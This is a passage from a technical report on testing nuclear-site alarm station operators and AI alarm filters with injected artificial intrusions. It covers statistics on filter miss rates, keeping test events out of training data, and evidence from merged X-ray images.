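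The algorithm that combines several commercial sensors is closer to use, though Sandia was still writing it in September 2025. The commission's request for a study of its weaknesses suggests that regulators consider it a serious candidate for real sites. Its reported success in trials is encouraging, but trials with planned intrusions don't show what it would discard over years of normal operation.

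Current rules affect filters differently depending on where they are in the alarm system. If a sensor raises an alarm and a filter then hides it, the plant still has to assess the alarm, record its cause and make sure operators in both stations know the outcome. A plant might argue that the software had done the assessment, but it would be hard to claim that operators knew the outcome of alarms they had never seen. The plant could also ask the commission to approve an alternative measure, but it would have to show that the measure gave equivalent protection.

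An algorithm that combines raw sensor signals and decides whether to raise an alarm may avoid the issue. On a plain reading, a signal that never becomes an alarm needs no assessment and no recorded cause. But if an intruder caused the signal, the site has still missed that person, and without an alarm record there may be nothing to review afterwards. Regulators could fix this by requiring plants to keep the rejected signals together with the video.

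The proposed rule would allow more use of technology by replacing the fixed minimum level of lighting with a general requirement to detect and assess at all times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission justifies the change by saying that advanced systems have better range, accuracy and reliability than people watching under that lighting. That may be true of a thermal camera that shows a person in the dark, but it doesn't mean that software is better than people at deciding whether the person is a threat. A plant that relies on software for that decision would need separate evidence that the software does it well.

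## How could artificial intrusions be put into a working alarm station?

Unannounced tests with a real person give each operator only a few scored decisions a year. Injected events could provide more than a hundred, if an artificial intruder requires the same work from the operator as a real one. Researchers have tried inserting images into surveillance video with discouraging results, but the reasons for those results are useful to anyone designing a system for an alarm station.

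### Experiments with surveillance video

The UK Home Office's Scientific Development Branch had tested camera operators with filmed video, but the participants knew they were being tested and probably concentrated harder than they would at work. *Threat image projection in CCTV* (Neil, Thomas and Baker, 2007) therefore proposed the method used in airports. Software would superimpose a threat on the live camera feed at random moments in a normal shift, and the operator's responses would give managers data on everyday performance.

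Drawing over a live camera picture is relatively easy. Perry's *Image Overlay* describes an early system that marked detected weapons on a security camera's picture. A video mixer laid the computer's display over the camera image and treated everything blue as transparent. The first version could move its marker only about ten times a second, so the marker jerked and lagged, and in a crowded room it was hard to tell who had the gun. A simpler text-based program on an old PC fixed the lag. An artificial intruder is harder to add than a marker that is meant to stand out, because it has to look like part of the scene.

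Donald's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (2011), reports the most detailed experiment. In it, 42 professional camera operators and 31 students watched a 90-minute video from a diamond processing plant and had to call out four actions associated with theft: picking something up, kicking it, flicking it with a broom, and grinding it into the sole of a shoe. The video contained 18 of these actions, none longer than two seconds.

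Donald divided the participants into three groups of similar observation skill. One group saw only the video. The other two also had to report 12 still images, which appeared abruptly for four seconds each. One of these two groups saw unrelated shapes and objects, such as a circle or a leaf, and the other saw photographs of people in the plant's uniform acting out the four actions.

| Group | People | Theft actions spotted, out of 18 | False alarms in 90 minutes |
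|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted images | 24 | 9.3 (51%) | 12.0 |
| Unrelated shapes | 26 | 8.5 (47%) | 12.2 |
| Posed figures | 23 | 9.3 (51%) | 11.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. *CCTV*, a *Security Journal* article evidently about the same experiment, mentions signs of better alertness but also no significant effect. Participants found about 90 percent of the inserted images, but those who found more of them did not find more thefts (correlation 0.08). Some called the shapes a "wake-up call", while others found them irritating and irrelevant.

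An earlier trial in the diamond industry, which Donald reviews, lasted almost four hours. Inserted images seemed to help slightly in the second 70 minutes and to hurt in the third, but again the differences weren't significant.

Donald offers several explanations. An X-ray image stays still while the screener searches it, but a theft on video is over in a moment, so the operator has to be looking at the right person at the right time. The inserted images were easy to notice because they appeared suddenly and didn't move, so participants could find them without studying anyone's behaviour. Participants also got no feedback, which TIP always gives. Donald concludes that scores on such images shouldn't be used to manage operators' performance.

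That conclusion is sensible, though the correlation is weak evidence for it. Twelve images are too few to score a person reliably. If each image were as informative about a person as an airport test image, the score's reliability would be only about 0.18, too low for it to correlate strongly with anything. The groups were also small, and from the spread of the scores I estimate that posed figures could have raised or lowered detection by about 12 percentage points without the experiment reliably showing it.

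Thefts were also frequent in the experiment, occurring every five minutes on average, so participants had good reason to expect one even without the inserted images. Artificial intrusions would change expectations much more in an alarm station, where a real intrusion may never happen.

Donald distinguishes operators who search the picture for small, quick actions from those who mainly respond to alarms and watch for larger movements, such as a person crawling under a fence. The second job is much closer to work in an alarm station, but only 13 of the 73 participants did it. Another 17 such operators were excluded, most of them probably for reporting so many false alarms that they seemed to be guessing. Among the 13, those who saw posed figures reported about twice as many false alarms as those who saw none, but only three people were in that group.

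Detection on video also depends heavily on the target. Other studies that Donald cites found detection rates of 91 percent for staged city-centre incidents and 85 percent for a person with an open umbrella, but 25 percent for diamond thefts. The rate for an intruder at a fence is probably closer to the umbrella figure on a clear day and to the theft figure in fog.

### Why video is harder than X-ray

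TIP software has to get only one picture right, but an artificial intruder who is visible for ten seconds in video at 25 frames a second appears in 250 pictures, which must also be consistent with each other. The figure must grow as it approaches the camera, doubling in height between 40 and 20 metres away, and its steps must match the ground it covers, or its feet will seem to slide.

The inserted figure's shadow must also match the lighting. A person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 3 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and about 10 metres long when it is 10 degrees above. A figure under two floodlights should cast two shadows. If rain, fog or a dirty lens blurs the scene, the figure must be blurred as much as everything else at that distance.

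In an X-ray, overlapping objects show through one another, but on video the nearer object hides whatever is behind it. An artificial intruder who passes behind a post must disappear from view, so the software needs data on how far the post is from the camera.

Fixed cameras make this easier, because engineers can measure the distances in each view once and store them. The task is much harder if the operator can turn or zoom the camera, since the figure then has to move with the view. If a neighbouring camera covers the same ground, the intruder must also appear there at the same moment from a different angle. Donald wrote in 2011 that no system could insert fully realistic events into live surveillance. Software has improved a great deal since then, but even with a more realistic figure, engineers still have to account for the other cameras and the sensors.

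Operators look at pictures and alarms together. CPNI, then the UK government's adviser on protecting important sites, lists checking alarms from perimeter sensors and tracking intruders among the usual purposes of site cameras. An injected intruder therefore has to trigger the right sensors in the right order. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second between two sensors 14 metres apart should trigger them ten seconds apart. If both alarms arrive together, or the second never comes, an experienced operator or a filter that combines sensor signals with video may detect the inconsistency.

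### Four ways to create an intrusion

Having a tester walk up to the perimeter solves all these problems, because the person, the shadow and the sensor signals are real. But it is labour-intensive. Giving 20 operators 125 events each would take 2,500 walks. At half an hour per walk, that is 1,250 hours, more than one full-time employee works in half a year. The walks are also difficult to keep secret, since the people who keep the tester safe have to know about them.

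A site can save most of that labour by recording the video and sensor signals from each walk and later playing both back as if they were live. The recording has to match the conditions outside, because a dry fence during a rainstorm would reveal the test. Recording each combination of 50 zones, three levels of daylight and four kinds of weather once would take 600 walks. Showing each recording once to each of 20 operators would supply 12,000 events.

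Recordings of foxes and blowing branches can go into the same library as the artificial intrusions. Because the cause of each recording is known, the site could measure how often operators mistake a harmless alarm for an intruder, as airports can with whole-bag images of harmless luggage. The main drawback is that a replay hides the live view of the zone while it runs.

A composited intruder is a figure that software draws into the live picture. The background is current, so the weather is right, and much of the real scene stays visible. The system is expensive to build, for the reasons above, but once it works, each extra event costs little, and the software can vary the intruder's route, clothing and speed. Traces of editing could still affect a filter.

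The simplest option is a false alarm with no image of an intruder. The console shows an alarm in a zone, and the operator checks the camera and sees nobody. This tests whether the operator responds and how quickly, but it can't test judgement, because a careful operator and a careless one will both record that they found no cause. Too many of these alarms could do harm by teaching operators that alarms usually have no cause.

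| Method | Realism | Cost | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks a test route | Highest, though testers may behave like testers | High for every event | Sensors, cameras, any filter and the operator |
| Replayed recording | High if light and weather match | Moderate: filming, then little per event | The operator's judgement of picture and alarms together, and a filter if the replay enters before it |
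| Composited intruder | Varies with the scene and the software | High to build, very low per event | The same, with more variety |
| Simulated alarm alone | Low | Very low | Speed of response and procedure |

Replayed recordings look like the best starting point for most sites. They need no new imaging technology, and an occasional live walk could show whether operators handle recorded and real people equally well.

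### How filtering changes the share of tests

How often artificial events would appear depends on how many are needed. The following calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the airport figure of about 125 test images per person for a reliability of 0.7, which may not hold for alarms. For example, if operators recognised nearly every intruder, their scores would differ less and the site would need more events to tell operators apart.

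An operator who worked 90 twelve-hour shifts in half a year, with 100 genuine alarms per shift, would see 9,000 genuine alarms. If 125 artificial intrusions were added, they would make up 1.4 percent of all alarms. If a filter then cut the genuine alarms to five per shift, or 450 in total, the same 125 injections would make up 22 percent.

| Reliability wanted | Injections in 90 shifts | Share of alarms without a filter | Share of alarms with a filter |
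|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 1.4% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 214 | 2.3% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 481 | 5.1% | 52% |

At the level that testing handbooks recommend for decisions about individuals, about a third to a half of the alarms would be artificial. The filter makes injection more necessary, because operators have fewer alarms to practise on and longer gaps between them, but it also makes injection much more obvious.

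A high share of tests isn't harmful in itself. For an ideal observer with a d' of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, raising the share of intrusions from 1.4 to 22 percent would raise detection from 13 to 64 percent. It would also raise the number of false reports in half a year, from 8 among the 9,000 unfiltered alarms to about 23 among the 450 filtered ones. If operators can't tell tests from real intrusions, they will look at a real intrusion as carefully as at a test.

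Operators could learn to tell artificial intruders from real ones. At a site with one real intrusion in ten years, an operator would see at least 2,500 artificial intruders for every real one, with or without the filter. Any flaw the artificial ones shared, such as a shadow that appears slightly late or the same tester's walk, would become familiar within months. With only five genuine alarms in a shift, operators would also have time to look for such flaws.

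Spreading the 125 injections over two years would reduce the tests' share of alarms to 6.5 percent, but a score that takes two years to collect is of little use for retraining someone. The site could instead add 20 harmless alarms a shift, taken from recordings or from the alarms the filter had removed. The tests would then make up 5.3 percent, but the operator would spend an extra 15 minutes a shift on the added alarms, at 45 seconds each.

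Alternatively, the site could use injections on shift to measure how well the alarm station as a whole is working, and assess individuals in a simulator. Ten injections per operator would make up about 2 percent of the filtered alarms. Across 20 operators they would give 200 results, enough to estimate a group hit rate of 90 percent to within about 4 percentage points.

### Timing, reveal and feedback

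Injected events should arrive at random, regardless of what has already happened in the shift. With 125 events in 90 shifts, the average is 1.4 per shift. If the timing is random, about one shift in four would have none and one in six would have three or more. Scheduling exactly one per shift would be easier to manage, but an operator who had already dealt with it could relax for the rest of the shift.

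Random timing also has to cover nights, bad weather and busy periods, because operators will notice if tests never come during a storm. The site may still need to withhold tests while operators are dealing with something serious, so it should record those periods and not assume that test scores apply to them. Laboratory results give some reason to place more tests late in a shift, since a few extra artificial signals kept students from becoming stricter about what they reported. However, that experiment lasted an hour, and a shift may last twelve.

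At an airport, the message revealing the test appears when the screener presses a button. An alarm station operator makes a series of decisions, so the site has to choose when the message appears. If it appears as soon as the operator marks the alarm as an intrusion, the test covers only recognition. If it appears after the operator has described the intruder and the location to the response force, the test also covers communication. A later reveal measures more, but it raises the risk that armed responders will react to someone who isn't there. One compromise is to have the operator's call go to a supervisor who knows about the test.

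The system also needs a rule for misses. It could reveal the test when the operator records a harmless cause or when a time limit runs out. It should then replay the recording with the intruder marked, because an operator who only reads "missed" won't learn what to look for. In either case the live picture must return immediately, and the operator should check the zone again, as a screener must inspect the bag once the artificial gun has been removed.

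Feedback is worth this effort. The sonar experiments that found the clearest benefits combined artificial targets with feedback, while Donald's study gave no feedback and found no benefit. The tasks differed in many other ways, so feedback may not explain the different results. But Donald's participants said they were frustrated at not knowing whether they had been right, and alarm station operators work under the same uncertainty for years.

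### Live injection or simulator sessions

A simulator keeps false information out of the live security system. Sandia National Laboratories' *CAS Simulator* (CAS stands for central alarm station) sends simulated video and alarms to a separate network, where operators respond on screens like their own. Trainers can build scenarios with Sandia's software or use footage from their own site. Ready-made scenarios include an attack on a vault, protesters and a loss of communications.

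Sandia says that the simulator reproduces a site's own equipment, shows trainers how well operators are doing as a session runs, and costs less than tabletop or force-on-force exercises. Sandia developed the simulator and gives no data to support these claims. The basic advantage is still plausible, because operators in a simulator can make every decision an attack requires, including calls to the response force, without sending anyone to the fence.

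Simulators also measure skill much faster. An operator who spends 46 seconds on each alarm could judge 125 intrusions and 375 harmless events in about six and a half hours, which would fit into two or three sessions. Every operator could face the same events, so nobody would score badly because of an unlucky selection. The harmless events could also be used to measure each operator's false alarm rate.

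Donald's thesis offers some support for testing people away from the job. The groups were formed using an observation test that showed generic shapes unrelated to diamond plants. The professionals' scores on this test correlated at about 0.5 with the number of thefts they found, but their scores on images inserted into the video did not predict that number. A well-designed test away from the job may therefore measure a person's skill better than a poorly designed one during it.

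Operators know that a simulator session is a test, so it can't show how they behave ten hours into a quiet night shift. A person who recognises 95 percent of intruders in a simulator may still dismiss a real one after a month of alarms caused by foxes.

Testing operators both in a simulator and on shift would show whether they miss intruders because they can't recognise them or because of conditions on shift. If they recognise 90 percent of recorded intruders in the simulator but only 70 percent of similar recordings on shift, they have the skill, and the site should look at workload, fatigue and expectations. If they score 70 percent in both, they probably need training or better cameras. The site should split its recordings at random between the simulator and the live system, so that the two sets are about equally difficult and no operator sees the same intruder twice.

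## How can injected events test a filter without hiding what it misses?

A site can insert an artificial intrusion before or after an alarm station's filter. Downstream injection adds the event after the filter, so it always appears on the operator's screen. Upstream injection adds it before the filter, which treats it like any other alarm and may hide it.

Downstream injection is simpler because every event gets a response from an operator, but it tests only the operator. Upstream injection also tests the filter, which makes scoring harder. When the filter hides an artificial intruder, the operator does nothing, and a scoring program that only checks for a report will record a miss against an operator who never saw the event.

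### Recording where each event stopped

To tell whether the filter, the console or the operator caused a miss, the site has to follow each injected event through the system. Before an injection, the software writes the time, the zone and the true cause into a ledger that the filter can't read. Afterward, the software adds what the filter did with the event, whether the console displayed it and what the operator decided.

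| What happened to the event | Filter's record | Operator's record | Feedback to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter passed it and the operator reported it | Pass | Hit | Message that it was a test |
| The filter passed it and the operator dismissed it | Pass | Miss | Message and a replay |
| The filter hid it | Miss | No entry | None |
| No sensor responded | No entry | No entry | None |

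Some filters do more than pass or hide an alarm. If one like the design by Galiardi and colleagues wrongly guesses "animal" and the operator accepts the guess, the operator makes the final mistake, but the filter contributes to it. The ledger should therefore include the guess, so that the site can compare hit rates for events with a right guess, a wrong guess and no guess. A filter that only ranks alarms hides none of them, but the operator may see an intruder's alarm too late if it is at the bottom of a long queue. The site could set a time limit in advance and count an event as the filter's miss if its low rank kept the operator from seeing it within that limit.

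"Upstream" must also be defined precisely at sites with several layers of software. If one algorithm combines the sensor signals and another evaluates the video, an event inserted between them tests only the second. The method in Speed's patent looks for patterns across several alarms, so it would be right to reject a single artificial alarm with no path leading to it, and that rejection wouldn't show the site how the method handles real intrusions.

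### The detection chain

The standard formula for detection has two factors, one for the sensor and one for the operator. National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of US training slides, still gives it in that form. A filter adds a third factor:

probability of detection = probability that the sensor responds × probability that the filter passes the alarm × probability that the operator reports what the filter passed

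Each factor covers only the events that got through the previous step. Suppose 200 artificial intrusions reach the filter as alarms. The filter passes 180 of them, and operators report 162.

- filter: 180/200 = 90 percent
- operators: 162/180 = 90 percent
- filter and operators together: 162/200 = 81 percent

If the sensors respond to 95 percent of intrusions, the whole system detects 77 percent of them (0.95 × 0.81). The sensor figure has to come from separate tests with real people, because replaying an alarm tests only what happens after a sensor has responded.

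If the 20 hidden events counted against the operators, their score would be 81 percent, and some might have to retrain because of the filter's mistakes.

The same slides give a fuller version in which detection also depends on the time needed for communication and assessment and on the nuisance alarm rate. A filter can improve both, which is the main argument for installing one. It increases overall detection only if operators improve enough to offset the intruders it removes. If operators recognise 70 percent of intruders without a filter, they must recognise 71.4 percent of those passed by a 98 percent filter to detect as many overall (0.70/0.98). With a filter that passes only 90 percent, they must recognise 77.8 percent. If operators already recognise 95 percent unaided, no improvement could make up for the 90 percent filter.

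### Why operators can look better behind a filter

A distant figure in heavy rain is hard for both software and people to detect. The intruders that a filter hides may therefore be harder to spot than average, and those that reach the operator easier, which statisticians call a selection effect.

In the example above, suppose the same operators had judged all 200 events before the site installed the filter, and had reported the same 162 of the 180 that the filter would pass and 8 of the 20 that it would hide.

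| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intrusions that raise an alarm | 200 | 200 |
| Shown to operators | 200 | 180 |
| Reported by operators | 170 | 162 |
| Operators' score | 85% | 90% |
| Share of all 200 that the site catches | 85% | 81% |

The operators' score rises by five points although nobody has become better at the job, and the share of intruders the site catches falls by four points. Comparing operators' scores before and after the installation would therefore be misleading. The last row is a fair comparison if the site uses events of the same kind and difficulty both times.

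The filter does less harm in this example than its miss rate suggests. It hides 20 intruders, but operators would have missed 12 of them anyway. To make up for the other eight, operators would have to report 170 of the 180 events they still see, or 94 percent, which might be possible with a quieter console.

The filter also changes which harmless alarms operators see. If operators mistake two of 100 harmless alarms for an intruder, their false alarm rate is 2 percent. A filter that removes the 95 easiest may leave those two among the remaining five, which raises the rate to 40 percent. Together with the hit rates in the table, this would cut the operators' d' from about 3.1 to 1.5 without any change in their ability.

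The opposite could also happen. A filter may, for unknown reasons, hide some intruders that anyone would recognise. The operators' score would then fall after installation, and the filter would reduce detection by nearly as much as its miss rate suggests.

### Testing a copy of the filter

Most events injected upstream of the filter never need to reach a person. A site can run a second copy of the filter beside the live one, feed it recorded intrusions and log its output. Because operators don't see these events, the test can use far more of them than anyone could review. Three thousand ten-second events would take just over eight hours to run, even at normal speed.

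The copy must run the same version of the filter as the live system, with the same settings and the same processing of incoming data. A few events should also go through the live filter to confirm that the two agree. The weekly alarm checks can help, because a filter that hides the technician's alarm will make the check fail. But they are a poor sample of intrusions if the same few people make the same short walk each time.

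Engineers can also run the filter in parallel before it has any influence on the alarm station. The filter classifies every real alarm, but the operators still see them all. Sandia built a similar system for testing sensors. *A Nuisance Alarm Data System for Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors* (Ream, 1990) describes a personal computer that recorded video of each alarm and stored the alarm, its assessed cause and the weather in a database. With records like these from all four seasons, engineers could compare the filter's classification of every alarm with the operator's. They should review disagreements in both directions, since the operator may be wrong.

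Real alarms alone would reveal few of the filter's misses, because intrusions cause hardly any of these alarms. A test of a medical filter had the same weakness by design. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) describes software that suppresses false alarms from remotely monitored patients. Its developers tested it on 98 synthetic cases, all of them false alarms. This gave them a clear standard for scoring, but a program that suppressed every alarm would have scored 98 out of 98.

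When the attacks are known, testers can count how many real alerts a filter discards. *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods* (2022) describes an experiment on computer intrusions in which a detector raised 105 alerts, 41 of them false. One filter reduced the false alerts to 14 and kept every real one. A stricter filter removed 93 percent of the false alerts but would have missed 39 percent of the real ones, or about 25 of 64. The stricter filter would have looked better if it had been judged only by how much work it saved.

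The site can then measure the operators with a small number of events injected downstream of the filter. It should choose them at random from the same library, including events that the filter would hide, and also run them all through the copy. The operators' score on all the events can be compared with their score before the filter was introduced. Their score on the events that the copy passed should be used for the detection chain. Ten events for each of 20 operators would supply 200, as in the example, and give the group's overall hit rate to within about five percentage points.

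Sites that deliver events to operators only through the live filter need to inject extra events to make up for the ones it hides. If the filter passes 90 percent of events, a site would have to inject about 139 per operator for each to receive 125.

### Reviewing what the filter hides

Artificial events test a filter only on situations that somebody thought of. The alarms it hides may involve other situations, so a person should regularly review a random sample of those alarms.

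Experience in computer security suggests that nobody will do this unless it is someone's job. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, analysts add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed a public collection of such rules over nine years. People added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years, because removing them was nobody's task. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack. An alarm station could make the same mistake by relaxing its filter during a stormy winter and never tightening it again.

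The filter at the hypothetical 50-zone site hides 95 harmless alarms a day. A supervisor who reviewed five of them each day, at 45 seconds each, would spend less than four minutes a day and review 1,825 in a year.

This sample can't rule out that the filter has hidden intruders. If none of the 1,825 sampled alarms turns out to be an intrusion, the site can be 95 percent confident that intrusions make up less than about 0.16 percent of the hidden alarms. But that could still mean up to about 57 intrusions among the year's 34,675 hidden alarms, far more than any site would tolerate.

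The sample is much more likely to include ordinary people, such as guards, contractors and maintenance staff, who also set off sensors. A filter that labels a guard as background has made the same error that would hide an intruder, so the site can discover the error without waiting for an attack. If 1 percent of the hidden alarms showed a person, the sample would contain about 18 such alarms a year.

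The supervisor could review a larger share of the alarms the filter was least certain about, where mistakes are probably more common. The site would then have to allow for the uneven sampling. If the supervisor sees one in five of the uncertain alarms and one in 50 of the others, each mistake found among the others represents about 50 in that group.

Reviewers will also expect the alarms to be harmless, since the filter has already classified them that way. Adding some artificial intruders that the filter hid in the parallel run would show whether the reviewers are still looking carefully.

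### How many events a claim requires

If a filter misses a share p of intrusions, the chance that it passes n independent events without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p, the site needs enough events to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
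| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row matches a proposed goal for sensors. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposes a design goal of 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. For sites that hold the most sensitive nuclear material, it recommends performance tests at least every six months. If a filter only had to meet the same goal, it could hide one in ten of the intruders the sensor detects. Sensor and filter together would then catch only 81 percent of intruders, even if operators made no mistakes.

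Filters for computer security alerts usually have to meet the goal in the second row. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define the miss rate as the probability that the filter suppresses a malicious alert, and say that working systems typically keep it below 2 percent. Because a miss does so much more harm than a false alert, they recommend setting an acceptable miss rate first and then suppressing as many harmless alerts as that limit allows. However, few of the 87 main studies they surveyed tested a system in normal operation. A nuclear site would presumably want a limit lower than 2 percent.

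Early tests of perimeter filters were too small to measure low miss rates. Sanders (1990) described a neural network that learned to separate intrusions from nuisance alarms using two types of sensor. The test set contained 120 intrusions. Even if the network had detected all of them, the test would only have shown that its miss rate was below about 2.5 percent.

A filter must be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5 percent of intrusions would get through 299 events without a miss only 22 percent of the time, and one that misses 0.1 percent would do so 74 percent of the time. The site can allow for some misses by using more events. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes 473 events if one miss is allowed, or 628 if two are. The site has to choose the number of events beforehand, because adding events until the result looks good makes the claim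 too optimistic.

The events must also be independent. A filter that hasn't changed gives the same result for the same recording every time, so repeated showings don't count as new tests. The library of 600 recorded walks described earlier could supply 12,000 tests of operators, but only 600 tests of the filter. If the filter passed all 600, its miss rate would be below about 0.5 percent.

Short clips from one video are only a little better. Galiardi and colleagues used a sliding window to cut several clips from each video. This is a sensible way to get training data, but clips of the same person in the same weather aren't separate intrusions, so 299 clips from 30 videos would support a much weaker claim than the table suggests. Their results also show why overall accuracy can't replace a measured miss rate. Two of their models were about equally accurate, but one missed fewer intrusions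 and the other raised fewer false alarms. Which model did which depended on how they sampled the video.

Producing hundreds of separate intrusions takes money and space. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (July 2025) that budgets often make it difficult to get a meaningful number of test samples. It suggests dedicated test beds, where staff can try equipment in many conditions without disturbing the site's operations or security. It also recommends storing results in a data library that can justify the probabilities used in a site's evaluation. A test bed with the same cameras and sensors as the real perimeter would be a good place to record artificial intrusions. The recordings would also help meet the IAEA's requirement that different experts using the same test plan get comparable results.

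Engineers have to repeat the test each time they retrain the filter or change its settings. A parallel run makes this easy, but if they keep adjusting the filter until it passes the whole library, they have fitted it to the library. The site should hold back some recordings for the final test and add new ones regularly. Because alerts change over time, Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing filters on alerts more recent than the training data and reporting how performance declines.

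The resulting claim covers only threats like those injected. Suppose 15 of the 299 events take place in fog, where the filter misses one intruder in ten. There is a 21 percent chance that the filter will miss none of the 15, and staff would then believe that it works in fog. Making the 1 percent claim separately for each of four kinds of weather would take 4 × 299, or 1,196 events. Even then, the test would provide no evidence about an intruder who behaves unlike anyone in the library, and the claim would still assume that the filter responds to artificial events as it does to real ones.

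### Keeping operators' answers out of the training data

Many filters learn from the people they assist. According to Ndichu and colleagues, developers of security filters commonly train them on analysts' past decisions. The security software company Splunk describes its own model, which learns from alerts that analysts have tagged as false and automatically flags similar new ones. Galiardi and colleagues planned to use operators' reviews as retraining data.

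This becomes dangerous once some of the alarms are artificial, because an operator who mistakes an injected intruder for a fox will record a nuisance alarm. If that record enters the training data, the filter learns to hide similar intruders. An operator who sees 125 injected intruders in half a year and misjudges 10 percent of them would add 12 or 13 wrong examples to the 450 genuine alarms.

Correct answers could do even more harm, because the log may give the cause of the alarm as "test" after the system reveals it. A training program that treats everything except a confirmed intrusion as harmless would also use the other 112 or so intruders as examples of harmless alarms. The filter would learn from all 125 that a person at the fence can be ignored, and the site might have no real intrusions on record to correct it.

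The filter's own decisions can also come back as training data. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) had too few labelled alerts, so it counted as false positives everything that existing rules had removed as benign activity. This saved a lot of labelling, but if a rule had wrongly removed an attack, the new model would learn the same mistake. Similarly, if an alarm station's filter hid an artificial intruder and logged it as harmless, a model trained on those logs would learn to hide similar events.

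A small amount of contamination may do little damage. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that learns from records of normal work to look for insider attacks at a large company. Its false alarm rate stayed below 0.01 percent in a simulated attack even after its developers added small amounts of random noise and misleading data. But operators' mistakes aren't random, and they probably cluster on the same difficult images, such as distant figures in poor light, where the filter most needs correct examples.

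Before each retraining, the site should use the ledger to remove every injected event from the training data, along with the operator's answer and the filter's verdict. The number removed should match the number in the ledger for that period. If it is lower, some artificial intruders are still in the data.

Engineers may still want to train the filter on artificial intrusions, since real ones are so scarce. *Facade* learned from synthetic examples of suspicious activity, without any real attack data. When a site trains its filter this way, the labels should come from the ledger and not from the operators, and the site should never test the filter on the same recordings, because a filter will usually do better on events it has already learned from.

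## Do artificial events predict how an algorithm handles real ones?

A filter that passes 299 artificial intruders in a row can recognise artificial intruders, but security managers at a nuclear site need to know whether it would recognise real ones. Airport security managers similarly need to know whether a screener with a high TIP score would catch a real bomb.

An algorithm that does well on artificial events may do worse on real ones, for two reasons. First, the software that merges a threat into an image may leave traces, such as an edge that is slightly too sharp, and the algorithm may respond to those instead of the threat. An image that looks realistic to screeners may still contain traces that an algorithm might use. Second, the artificial threats may be too alike, so that an algorithm finds all of them and still misses a knife with a different shape.

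The clearest evidence comes from X-ray images of bags, because researchers have borrowed threat image projection to produce training data for detection software.

### Detectors trained on merged X-ray images

Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, started with 7,603 real X-ray images of bags scanned with a firearm, part of a firearm or a knife inside. They made an equally large artificial set by merging pictures of 123 threats into 3,366 images of harmless bags. They then trained four detector designs on the real images, on the artificial images, and on a half-and-half mixture of the same total size. They tested the resulting twelve detectors on images held back from training.

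They scored each detector by mean average precision. For each type of threat, average precision summarises how many threats the detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct, across all alarm thresholds. The score is the mean over the three types, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best of the four designs.

| Training images | Score on real images | Score on merged images |
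|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Merged | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half real, half merged | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The detector trained on real images and the one trained on merged images both score 0.91 on merged images, but on real images the detector trained on real images scores ten points higher than the other. Testing only on merged images would have missed this difference.

For each set of training data, the design that scored highest on merged images also scored highest on real ones, so an artificial test might help a site choose between designs trained on the same data. But across all twelve detectors the two scores correlate at only about 0.46, mainly because scores on merged images didn't show which detectors had been trained on unsuitable data.

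Bhowmik and colleagues attribute the gap to domain shift, a systematic difference between the training and test data. Their artificial set contained fewer threats than the real one, and the threats were different. Scores fell most for knives. With the best design, training on merged images instead of real ones cut the score on real knives from 0.85 to 0.66, but on real firearms only from 0.91 to 0.86. The missed knives that the researchers examined looked very different from the ones they had inserted.

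This suggests that lack of variety was a large part of the problem, but the merged images differed from the real ones in both their threats and how they were made, so the experiment can't rule out that traces of merging also contributed. To separate the two causes, researchers could scan a bag with an object inside, then scan the same bag and object separately and merge those two scans. Any difference in the detector's response to the real and merged images would then come from the merging. The score of 0.88 may also be higher than the detector would reach at an airport, because the real training and test images were scanned under the same conditions, which airport luggage would match less closely.

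### What merging does to an image

In Bhowmik and colleagues' method, a merged pixel is 90 percent threat and 10 percent bag. When objects really overlap, the shares of the beam they let through multiply, so the knife (30 percent) and the bag (60 percent) in the earlier example let 18 percent through together. The weighted average is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30, or 33 percent, making the pixel lighter than the knife alone, which no real overlap could do. This calculation is only a rough guide because the images use false colours, but a detector could learn this kind of trace. *STING-BEE* (2025), which describes a newer baggage inspection system, multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, as the physics suggests.

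The merging method also affects how people perform. Researchers showed 12 airport screeners threats merged by TIP software and by a training program, which produced slightly different colours. The screeners found more of the TIP threats and were more confident about them. The researchers concluded that the training program's images were more realistic. That is plausible, but the sample was small, and a harder image isn't necessarily more realistic. Still, the result shows that a software update could change an airport's hit rate even if its screeners haven't changed.

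Generative models avoid merging two pictures but introduce other problems. In *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to draw prohibited items into X-rays of real bags. They kept the real bags because the bags the model generated looked too unlike real luggage. The items it drew were also too clear, since in real luggage other things usually cover part of them. The researchers warn that a detector could overfit to such images, learning their peculiarities instead of what threats have in common. To prevent this, they blend another object from the same bag over the item.

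Their images improved detection by 1.2 percent in mean average precision over earlier ways of making artificial images. They are meant to supplement real images, whereas the 2019 mixture replaced half of the real images with artificial ones and did worse than real images alone. Neither result shows that artificial images are a fair test, because an image can teach a detector something useful and still be much easier to detect than a real threat.

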